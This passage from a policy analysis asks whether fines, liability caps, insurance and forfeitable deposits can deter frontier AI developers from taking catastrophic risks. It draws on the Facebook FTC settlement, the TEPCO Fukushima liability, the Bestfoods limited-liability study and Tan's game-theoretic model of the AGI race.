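There is no AI Act fine to study. The best-known test of a very large penalty on a technology company is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data. It had opened its investigation after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users.

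US law capped the fine in this case at a fixed amount per violation, then $42,530, rather than a percentage of revenue, so the total depended on how one counted violations. The $5 billion fine was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, three times the share that Article 101 allows. It was a little under 1% of the company's market value, almost the same proportion as the $8.3 billion fine on the $850 billion developer in the first hypothetical case.

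Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on 12 July 2019, when news broke that the FTC had approved the settlement. That added about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. The rise is weaker evidence that the fine was meaningless than critics often claim, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The price already reflected most of the cost, and the settlement removed the risk of something worse. The shares had also jumped in April, but Facebook announced strong quarterly results on the same day. The price does show that investors didn't expect the settlement to damage the business. The shares had fallen by more than a tenth within about a week of the Cambridge Analytica reports in March 2018, but they recovered even that loss by May.

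The FTC approved the $5 billion settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it left Facebook's advertising business and its incentives intact, and that the company might have gained more from the violations than it was paying. He also criticised the broad immunity it gave to executives. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, thought the penalty too small to deter and would have taken Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to court. The majority replied that a court would probably have awarded less, after years of delay. That may well be true, but it does not show that $5 billion was enough to make the violations unprofitable, which nobody could determine without an estimate of Facebook's gain.

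In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook, by then renamed Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed the accusations and called the move a political stunt. Some of the alleged conduct predated the 2019 settlement, so the fine could not have deterred it. The original violation is better evidence that penalties can fail to deter, because Facebook was already under an order backed by financial penalties when it allegedly broke its promises.

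Shareholders sued Facebook's directors in Delaware, claiming that the company had overpaid the FTC by about $4.9 billion so that the agency would not name Zuckerberg personally. The defendants denied it. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, so no court ruled on the claim. The settlement, disclosed that November, was worth $190 million to the company. If the claim was correct, most of the record fine was paid to protect one man at the shareholders' expense, and the threat to him influenced the company far more than the penalty it expected to face itself.

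### Larger fines or more inspections

Nobody can observe what Facebook would have done without the fine, so studies of many companies are more useful. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of research on corporate crime, compared laws, punishments, regulatory policies and combinations of these. Punishment alone had no reliable deterrent effect. Policies built on consistent inspections, with some cooperation or education, looked more promising, and the combinations did best. The underlying studies were uneven, and few were experiments. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, which can make punishment look ineffective or even harmful in a simple comparison.

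Random assignment avoids that problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors could impose fines, so the result applies to inspections backed by penalties.

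Inspections that were unlikely to lead to severe penalties had much less effect in an experiment with 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the environmental regulator inspected half of the plants about twice as often as the rest and found more violations, but average emissions hardly changed. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and most of the extra inspections went to plants it was never going to punish severely.

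Fines can work when companies expect regulators to impose them. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from other mills, which apparently concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

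Publicity can have a similar effect. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the US workplace safety agency's practice of issuing press releases only about penalties above a certain size. A press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry by 73%, a reduction that would have taken about 210 inspections to achieve without publicity. The AI Office could try something like this cheaply by publishing its findings on the summer's incidents.

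How an agency distributes its fines also matters. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled American air pollution enforcement, in which repeat violators face closer monitoring and higher fines. They estimated that treating all violators alike, while keeping total fines the same, would raise pollution damage by 164%. This figure comes from a simulation and depends on assumptions about what plants pay to comply.

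Most of this evidence favours making sanctions more certain before making them larger. It probably applies to cheap precautions, such as reporting an incident or securing a test environment, but it applies less well to delaying a major release. A factory owner can often fix a machine or a filter for less than they would lose by ignoring the regulator, so a higher chance of inspection is enough to persuade them. In the example of the $1.5 trillion company, the expected sanction had to be at least $3.5 billion. Even if the Commission caught every violation and always imposed the maximum fine, a 3% cap could reach that amount only for a developer with turnover above $117 billion, about three times the projected 2026 figure.

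## TEPCO after Fukushima, when liability exceeded the company

If lawmakers abolished every statutory cap, the asset ceiling would still limit what a developer could lose. Japan has placed no cap on nuclear operators' liability since the 1960s, and the Fukushima Daiichi accident tested that rule. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami into the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant, and three reactors melted down. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* reports that the disaster displaced more than 160,000 people at one point. TEPCO owes them compensation rather than a civil penalty, but the two are much alike to a company deciding how much to spend on safety, since both are money it would lose after an accident.

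### A liability without limit

Under Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961), a reactor's operator must pay for all nuclear damage, without limit, whether or not it was at fault. Nobody else is liable, so victims cannot sue the firm that built the reactor. The operator is exempt only if the cause was an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". Before running a reactor, it must arrange ¥120 billion of financial security for the site. Anyone who runs one without this security faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ¥1 million (less than $7,000), or both. Private insurers don't cover earthquakes, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024) explains, so operators pay the state an annual fee for an indemnity that does, up to the same ¥120 billion.

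Japan is one of the few countries that leave a nuclear operator's liability unlimited. After the accident, its power companies asked for a cap, with the state paying everything above it. According to the industry association JAIF, Japan kept unlimited liability because people near the plants, and the public generally, would have been reluctant to accept a utility that did not bear full responsibility. This concern about public trust would hold even if unlimited liability deterred nobody.

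The costs soon far exceeded the compulsory security of ¥120 billion. By late October 2012, victims had received about ¥1.33 trillion, eleven times that amount (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). TEPCO's business plan of January 2026, as summarised by Japan IR (2026), expected compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion. The Nation's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* puts the cost of dismantling the plant at ¥8 trillion. Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) takes its ¥23.4 trillion total for the whole accident from a commentary by the Kyodo news agency. If that figure is right, the compulsory security would cover about half of one percent of the total.

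The total could easily rise. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the three reactors hold about 880 tons of melted fuel debris, and that TEPCO's robots had removed a few grams by April 2025. Full-scale removal will not start before fiscal 2037.

TEPCO cannot pay ¥23.4 trillion from its earnings. For fiscal 2026 it forecast ¥168.3 billion in ordinary income, a measure of profit before tax and one-off items. At that rate, earning the full sum would take 139 years.

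### How TEPCO survived

Under the 1961 act, when an operator owes more than its financial security covers, the government must give it the aid it needs to compensate victims, if the government considers the aid necessary for the purposes of the act and parliament authorises the money. One of those purposes is "the sound development of the nuclear industry".

In September 2011 the state set up a corporation to channel money to operators in this position, so that victims would be paid promptly and the electricity supply would continue. By April 2022 the government had provided TEPCO with ¥10.2 trillion in interest-free loans for compensation and clean-up, according to an official audit reported by Claims Journal (2022). The corporation's payments to TEPCO had reached ¥11.48 trillion by March 2026, according to Japan IR. The state also took a controlling stake in TEPCO in 2012, so its shareholders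 lost heavily. But the company stayed in business, and in June 2025 it loaded fuel into a reactor at another of its plants.

It is hard to blame the government for rescuing TEPCO, because bankruptcy would have left evacuees competing with bondholders for payment in a region that still needed electricity. But anyone could have foreseen a rescue, since the promise of aid had been in law for fifty years. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of caution that comes from expecting a government bailout. A company that expects to be rescued stands to lose even less than the value of its assets, which would otherwise cap its losses.

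### The postponed defences

In 2002 the Japanese government published a long-term assessment of earthquake risk off the coast. The assessment implied a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), and the wave that struck the plant was up to 15 metres high. CNIC, an anti-nuclear campaign group, summarises what seismologists and TEPCO employees told the criminal court in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*. According to their testimony, the company could have predicted that a tsunami might rise above the plant's ground level, flood the buildings and cut the power. CNIC adds that employees had asked for protective measures and the executive committee had approved them, but senior managers delayed or rejected them.

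Judges have mostly viewed the managers more favourably. The criminal court doubted in 2019 that the assessment was "objectively reliable". In the evacuees' case that TRT World covered, the Tokyo High Court found that a sea wall built to the tsunami estimate of the time would not have kept the water out. If so, even prompt spending might not have prevented the flooding, and the only sure precaution would have been to shut the plant until better defences were ready. According to CNIC, the judges who heard the shareholders' appeal in 2025 gave weight to how a shutdown would have affected electricity supply and prices.

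A hypothetical example shows how a company's limited worth can weaken the deterrent effect of uncapped liability. Suppose a ¥50 billion sea wall would certainly prevent a ¥23.4 trillion accident, and the company that must pay for it is worth ¥3 trillion. If the company expected to bear the whole loss, it would build the wall if it put the odds of an accident during the wall's life above 1 in 468. If it can lose only ¥3 trillion, it builds the wall only if it puts the odds above 1 in 60. If its owners expect a rescue to leave them with a third of their money, the threshold rises to 1 in 40. At odds between 1 in 468 and 1 in 40, the wall is worth building, but a company expecting that rescue doesn't build it, even though it is legally liable for the whole loss.

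Suppose the managers put the odds at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then ¥23.4 billion even with full liability and unlimited assets, and they still don't build. This is the problem of optimistic executives again, and it makes Fukushima hard to interpret. Unlimited liability had been in force since before the plant existed, yet TEPCO did not build adequate defences in time. Its managers may have cared too little because the company could not lose more than it had, or they may not have believed the forecast. They may also have hoped that a tsunami of that size would count as an exceptional natural disaster and excuse the company, though courts have kept ordering TEPCO to pay. Nobody can tell from the record which of these reasons mattered, or what the same managers would have done under a liability cap.

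### ¥13 trillion from four people

When a company cannot lose enough money to make it careful, its executives might be made to pay damages personally. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13.32 trillion, about $97 billion at the time (Fortune, 2022). Forty-eight shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, so the money would have gone to TEPCO, not directly to evacuees. The award was thought to be the largest in any Japanese civil case, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025).

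Split equally among the four executives, the ¥13.32 trillion award came to ¥3.33 trillion each. An executive whose entire wealth is ¥500 million would lose all of it to a ¥500 million award and could lose no more to a ¥13.32 trillion one. If the executive sees a 10% chance that a court will hold them liable after an accident, the expected loss is ¥50 million with either award, although the second is more than 26,000 times larger. Raising the chance to 50% would raise the expected loss to ¥250 million.

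Ruin costs a person more than their savings, of course. It takes future earnings and a reputation, and the fear of it may well make a director careful. But a far smaller award would also ruin them. (The District Court was not trying to choose a deterrent. It added up what the accident had cost TEPCO in decommissioning, compensation and decontamination.)

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award, finding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The court found that the forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, as quoted in MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

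The criminal case had ended three months earlier. Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel voted twice to put three former executives on trial. The charges included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the forced evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made two of the acquittals final. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October.

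After the TEPCO case, an executive in a similar job would probably think a personal judgment quite unlikely. TEPCO is liable without proof of fault, but its executives were liable only if they should have foreseen the danger, and people can plausibly claim not to have foreseen a rare disaster. AI executives may find that defence harder to use, since several have publicly warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they could still say that nobody foresaw the particular failure.

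### When a US ruling protected parent companies

TEPCO is one company, and its managers had several possible reasons for delay, so pollution by American factories is a clearer test of limited liability. A parent company does not normally have to pay a subsidiary's debts, so a group can put its most polluting work in a subsidiary with few assets and lose only those assets if the clean-up costs more. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured the effect of a court ruling that strengthened this protection.

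The ruling concerned Superfund, the 1980 law under which the US Environmental Protection Agency can make whoever owned or operated a toxic site pay to clean it up. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. Courts covering about half of the plants in the study held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if it had the power to do so. Courts elsewhere required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a national rule that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

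Parent companies in the stricter regions therefore gained protection immediately, while little changed for the rest. Akey and Appel compared the change in pollution at plants in the two sets of regions between 1994 and 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main comparisons were between plants with the same parent and between plants using the same chemicals, which rules out most of the obvious alternative explanations, such as a parent that was becoming dirtier everywhere.

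Toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17%. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, as expected if liability was the cause. Output and employment didn't change detectably, but the plants became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution, so they seem to have made the same goods with less care. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, for which the parent's protection was most likely to matter.

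The emissions data come from the companies' own reports, though the agency audits them and can punish false ones. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground emissions, which can make percentage changes unreliable, but Akey and Appel found increases of 7.5% to 9.6% when they looked only at plants that had been polluting the ground before the ruling. A rise of 5% to 9% is real damage, but far from a collapse in standards. Other environmental rules still applied to these plants, and their parent companies could still lose the subsidiary.

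A later study linked each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society. This is weaker evidence, because companies that already pollute heavily may add layers to protect themselves.

An AI developer could use the same device. If it trained its riskiest models in a subsidiary worth $2 billion, and only the subsidiary were liable, the asset ceiling would fall from $850 billion to $2 billion while the group kept most of the gain. A serious penalty would therefore have to be collectible from the parent. California counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large, but that does not by itself make the affiliates liable for a penalty.

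### Price-Anderson and a capped design for AI

The United States caps liability for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, the operator of a power reactor must carry insurance. If an accident does more damage than the policy covers, every operator of a large reactor pays a share of the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Liability is limited to the total of the insurance and these shared payments, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

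The shared payments give each operator a reason to care how its competitors behave, because it can be billed for an accident at another company's plant. But they also weaken its own reason to be careful, because the operator that caused the accident pays no larger a share of the excess than the others do. In a pool of 100 reactors, a company whose only reactor had an accident would pay 1% of the excess. It would also lose its plant, which may deter it more than the payment.

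*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar design for AI. Developers alone would be liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", without fault and up to a cap, and would have to insure against this liability. Some object that a cap encourages recklessness, but Trout argues that a developer's assets already limit what it can be made to pay. A cap set well above that limit, with compulsory insurance behind it, makes more money available than a nominally unlimited liability that ends in bankruptcy.

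Insurance also counters some of the optimism that may have played a part in Fukushima. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they are willing to press ahead. An insured developer has to pay its premium now, whatever its executives believe about the risk. Trout also expects insurers to inspect their customers, as American nuclear insurers do with specialised engineers. One of those insurers requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the board and the regulator the warnings the two executives had ignored.

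This design is better than Japan's if the amounts are workable, but for the richest AI developers they no longer are. Trout doubted that raising the cap far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would produce more care. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, however, a $200 billion cap would now reduce liability to 13% of what the company could otherwise lose. A cap well above the company's value would have to be several trillion dollars, and according to Weil, liability insurers cover only up to about $10 billion. Trout would have the government back the risks that insurers cannot cover, which brings back the charity hazard unless the developer pays for that backing.

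Even if an insurer covered the full $200 billion, premiums would be too small to stop a valuable shortcut. Suppose the insurer noticed that a developer had skipped a test, adding a 0.1% chance of a loss that size. A fair increase in the premium would be $200 million, while the developer would gain $5 billion from racing. Refusing cover would have more effect, provided the law banned uninsured developers from operating and set a penalty above Japan's ¥1 million. The insurer would then be deciding who may develop advanced AI, much as a licensing authority does. In his later work, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, which would at least prevent a rejected developer from finding a laxer one.

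None of these arrangements works for an unrecoverable catastrophe. TEPCO's victims could claim compensation because Japan still had a government able to borrow trillions of yen and courts able to hear their cases. More than 12,000 people have joined dozens of lawsuits over the accident, as 张 reported in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. An Osaka court was still awarding damages in September 2026, when it granted about ¥90 million to 221 evacuees who had asked for ¥2.9 billion. An insurer would never have to pay for a disaster that left no courts and no claimants, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk or to inspect for it.

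Trout restricts his proposal to losses that are catastrophic "yet still insurable", and he defines a Critical AI Occurrence as any event that easily could have caused such losses, which includes near misses. Under ordinary liability, the developer would owe only for the harm a near miss did, so it would owe nothing if a dangerous model escaped and by luck caused no damage.

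## David Tan's model of a forfeitable deposit in a race

A regulator can act before any harm occurs by taking a deposit in advance and keeping the money if the developer breaks a rule. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes such a deposit for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The proposal is based on a model of why competitors might race towards a disaster that would ruin all of them. The model also matters for fines, because a developer's fear of its own destruction has no effect in Tan's model, although it is one of the two deterrents in the condition for a single firm.

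### Why shared ruin drops out

Two players compete to deploy AGI. Tan treats them as sovereign states, with the United States and China in mind, but most of the algebra applies equally to companies. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses four quantities:

- V is the value of the prize;
- I is what the leader spends on deployment;
- π is the probability that the system is safe, so 1 − π is the probability of catastrophe;
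- D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, expressed in money.

Tan also allows the follower a share of the prize, but he expects it to be close to zero, because he thinks the first state with AGI would dominate its rival in every field. With that share set to zero, the payoffs are

leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D

A player wants to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, because the follower gains no safety by holding back if the leader's system would destroy it too. The loss therefore cancels, which Tan calls the cancellation effect, and the condition for deploying is π × V > I. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

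Tan's argument is algebraic, but hypothetical figures make it easier to follow. Suppose the prize is worth $2 trillion, deployment costs $0.2 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each player $50 trillion, and the system is 90% likely to be safe. The leader expects 1.8 − 5 − 0.2, a loss of $3.4 trillion, and the follower expects to lose $5 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each assumes the other will deploy if it doesn't, and leading is $1.6 trillion better than following. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the difference would still be $1.6 trillion, because the leader would expect to lose $48.4 trillion and the follower $50 trillion.

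How valuable must the prize be before somebody deploys? Tan derives three answers.

- Racing players deploy once V exceeds I / π, which is $0.22 trillion in the example.
- A player with no rival would wait until it expected to break even, at (I + (1 − π) × D) / π, or $5.78 trillion.
- A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π, or $11.33 trillion.

Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region". A player in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger D raises the upper end of the region but not the lower end, so the region widens as the danger grows.

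The same thresholds look worse when stated as probabilities of safety. With a $2 trillion prize, racing players deploy as soon as the system is more than 10% likely to be safe. A player without a rival would wait for 96.5%, and the planner for 98.2%. Tan assumes that the probability of safety after research time τ is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. By that formula, reaching 98.2% takes about 38 times as long as reaching 10%.

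Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack survives. Waiting is then worth roughly zero instead of −$5 trillion, so D no longer cancels. With the same figures, a state would not strike first for a prize below $5.78 trillion, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

The cancellation has a fairly small effect on the size of the fine needed. A developer that is sure a rival will take the same risk anyway behaves like one whose executives see no risk. In the earlier example with the $5 billion gain, a fine about a fifth larger is enough to deter it.

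### What the deposit has to be

Before deploying, the leader would deposit capital with an independent custodian. It would get the money back after deploying safely, but lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification. Collection would be easy because the custodian would already hold the money, even if the developer had since gone bankrupt or had won the race and hired better lawyers. Detection would still be a problem, and Tan acknowledges that the scheme cannot work unless outsiders can observe and audit the certification.

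If K is the deposit, Tan writes the leader's payoff as

π × V − (1 − π) × (D + K) − I

The follower has posted nothing, so K does not cancel, and the value at which racing players deploy rises to (I + (1 − π) × K) / π. Tan sets this equal to the planner's threshold and finds that K must be 2D, the sum of the two players' losses, or $100 trillion in the example. He concedes that nobody could post that much, since D is the cost of global ruin and would exceed the balance sheet of any company or state. He treats the result as a direction for regulators to move in.

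This equation doesn't describe the scheme that Tan proposes. It charges the deposit with probability 1 − π, which means only if the system turns out to be unsafe. In the text, a leader that deploys without certification loses its deposit whatever happens afterwards. If forfeiture is certain, the payoff should be

π × V − (1 − π) × D − K − I

and the threshold is (I + K) / π. With π at 0.9, every deposit then needs to be only a tenth as large.

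| Aim (trillions of dollars) | Threshold for the prize | Deposit if forfeiture is certain | Deposit if it depends on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deposit | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop deployment for a prize of 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Reach private break-even | 5.78 | 5 | 50 |
| Reach the planner's threshold | 11.33 | 10 | 100 |

The second row is the relevant one for deterrence. To stop this deployment, the deposit has to cancel the $1.6 trillion advantage of leading over following, but it doesn't have to match the harm. Tan's 2D is a price for the whole risk. He admits that nobody could pay it, but a smaller deposit might still deter.

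Even $16 trillion would not be enough to deter a developer from risking an unrecoverable catastrophe, since Tan concedes that a liability triggered by the catastrophe would be ineffective. Making forfeiture certain nearly eliminates this problem. A developer that ignores money after a catastrophe still counts the loss in the nine cases out of ten in which it survives, so a deposit of about $1.8 trillion deters it.

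Tan gives another reason a deposit would deter existential risks. He says the leader faces Knightian uncertainty, meaning it cannot attach reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes. It therefore cannot tell a survivable failure from an existential one in advance, so whatever makes it cautious about one makes it cautious about both. This seems right, because the same flaw in a system could cause either. But Knightian uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a model whose players know π exactly, and the argument isn't needed if forfeiture is certain.

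A deposit of $1.6 trillion would exceed Anthropic's value of roughly $1.5 trillion and be about twelve times its cash and short-term investments. The largest deposit a developer can post is smaller than the largest fine it can pay, because it must have the money available before it deploys, when much of its value may depend on expectations for the product it is about to release. But if skipping one test is worth $5 billion and forfeiture is certain, a deposit slightly above $5 billion is enough to deter that shortcut, and a company with Anthropic's reserves could post it without much difficulty.

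Tan adds that even an inadequate deposit helps, since any increase in K raises the threshold and narrows the suicide region. But a higher threshold does not deter a developer whose prize still exceeds it. A $1 trillion deposit, certain to be forfeited, raises the threshold from $0.22 trillion to $1.33 trillion, so a developer facing a $2 trillion prize still deploys and writes off the deposit. Tan acknowledges that forfeiture can become "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

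Tan names catastrophe bonds as an alternative to an escrow account, but they would deter developers much less. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors in such a bond risk losing everything in return for a high yield. It presents AI catastrophe bonds as protection for developers, and suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence. The bonds might raise money for victims of a survivable disaster, but the forfeited capital would belong to the investors, and the developer would lose only what it paid in yield.

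### The developer that thinks it is safer

So far both players have had the same π. Tan then lets each believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of leading becomes

π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival))

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, represents the catastrophe that the player believes it prevents by winning the race. This term brings D back into the calculation, now as a reason to deploy.

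Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. The premium is then $5 trillion, which raises the advantage of leading from $1.6 trillion to $6.6 trillion. The deposit needed to stop the developer rises by $5 trillion if forfeiture is certain, and to $66 trillion if forfeiture depends on failure. A gap of one percentage point is enough to change behaviour. If the developer puts its rival at 89% instead, the premium is $0.5 trillion. This exceeds the $0.2 trillion cost of deployment, so the developer would want to lead even if the prize were worthless.

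Two rivals can both hold this belief, though at most one can be right. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. He reads Dario Amodei of Anthropic as arguing that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and notes that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. If such beliefs are sincere, the one-firm condition leaves out a reason executives would accept a fine. They would be paying to prevent what they consider a worse outcome, and the more they feared a catastrophe, the more they would be willing to pay.

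Tan therefore expects that a survivable disaster would not slow the race and might speed it up, by persuading everyone that D is larger than they had thought. But an accident is also evidence about π. A company whose own model has just escaped should become less confident that it is the careful one.

The premium can favor either leading or following. If the rival's system is 90% safe and the developer knows its own is 85% safe, the advantage of leading is 1.7 − 0.2 − 2.5, or −$1 trillion, so the developer would rather follow. Any developer that rated itself about three percentage points less safe than its rival would make the same choice, even without a deposit. The cancellation therefore depends heavily on the two systems being equally safe, but the two players need not have equally much to lose, since each compares only its own payoffs and its own D drops out either way.

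### Sharing the prize

A deposit makes leading more expensive. Tan's complementary proposal makes following less painful, by giving the follower a guaranteed share of the winnings. He takes the idea from the windfall clause, an arrangement for distributing very large profits from AI. With a share for the follower, racing players deploy once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2 × share) × π)

If the winner and the follower split the prize equally, the denominator is zero and no prize is large enough to make anyone rush. Raising the threshold to the planner's $11.33 trillion requires a follower's share of about 49%, and stopping the $2 trillion deployment requires just over 44%. Smaller shares have little effect because the threshold climbs steeply only as the split approaches one half. With 20% for the follower, the threshold is $0.37 trillion, compared with $0.22 trillion when the winner takes everything.

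This also weakens an objection to Tan's assumption that the follower gets nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. They may well be right, but on these figures a follower would still race if it kept a fifth or even a third of the prize, and would hold back only if the gains were split almost equally.

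Combining the deposit with prize-sharing makes each more realistic. If the follower is sure of a quarter of the prize, the leader's advantage falls from $1.6 trillion to $0.7 trillion, and a $0.7 trillion deposit is enough. Prize-sharing is harder to enforce because the payment comes after the race. A regulator takes the deposit while the developer still needs permission, but the follower would have to collect its share from a winner that, by Tan's assumption, dominates it militarily and economically. A treaty between states would offer little protection against such a winner. Two companies under the same government could make a more credible bargain, as long as the government remained stronger than either company.

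### Whether the rival will really deploy

The follower's payoff contains the full expected loss from catastrophe because Tan takes the rival's deployment as certain. Suppose instead that if one player waits, the other deploys with probability r, and otherwise nobody does and both get zero. A player then deploys only if

π × V − I > (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D

If r is 1, the right-hand side is zero and Tan's result holds. If r is lower, the size of the catastrophe again helps deter the player. In the example, where D is $50 trillion per player, deploying makes sense only if the player thinks its rival is more than 68% likely to deploy. If D were $500 billion, the player would deploy whatever it believed about its rival. If D were $500 trillion, it would have to be almost 97% sure that its rival would deploy.

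The deposit can be smaller when players are unsure whether their rival will deploy. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to deploy, a certain loss of $0.6 trillion is enough to deter them, compared with $1.6 trillion if each is certain the other will deploy. If both believe the other will hold back, neither needs a deposit to deter it, because deploying alone carries an expected loss of $3.4 trillion, while holding back yields zero.

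Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan for this reason. Their two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, each loses c. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. Each has a 50% chance of being first if both choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c.

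If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. With a prize of $2 trillion for the first country and nothing for the other, the gain from accelerating cannot exceed $1 trillion, even if the cautious country has no chance of winning. The expected shared cost of $5 trillion is well above that, so by this test two players with these incentives could hold back without any penalty.

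But mutual acceleration remains stable too. When one country is already accelerating, both bear c whatever the other does, so c cancels just as D does in Tan's model. The two papers therefore agree on the algebra but disagree about what each side can expect of the other. Tan makes this point in his reply, arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default.

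The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar case, in which the deciding factor is the probability of catastrophe. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and if one side builds, it either wins or ruins everybody. By the post's reasoning, a $2 trillion prize and a $50 trillion loss from catastrophe make mutual restraint stable once the risk passes about 3.8%, well below the example's 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how much trust restraint requires. If the follower loses $2 trillion when the leader wins, instead of winning nothing, a player in the example deploys once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to deploy, rather than 68%.

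Trust becomes harder with more competitors. Tan maintains that his result holds for more than two players, since D still appears in every payoff. More players also make his picture of an unstoppable rival more accurate. If four competitors each have only a 25% chance of deploying, there is a 68.4% chance that at least one does, which is just enough to make the fifth deploy in the example. The planner, who now counts five losses but still leaves out those of the billions of people outside the race, would wait for a prize of $28 trillion.

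For companies under one regulator, the deposit reduces the gain from deploying and gives each developer a reason to believe that the others will wait. Tan's equations include only the first effect, so they probably understate what a credible deposit could achieve within one country.

A forfeitable deposit would achieve less if only one side had to pay. Suppose an American developer forfeits $1.6 trillion for deploying without certification and a foreign rival forfeits nothing. The American company waits, the rival deploys, and everybody faces the same 10% risk as before. If the rival's system is only 80% safe, the expected loss to each player doubles from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. An unequal penalty can therefore do harm, but only if the rival is close enough behind to take the lead and would not have deployed anyway. If the American company is years ahead, the penalty gives it time for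 more safety research.

### When speed means less safety

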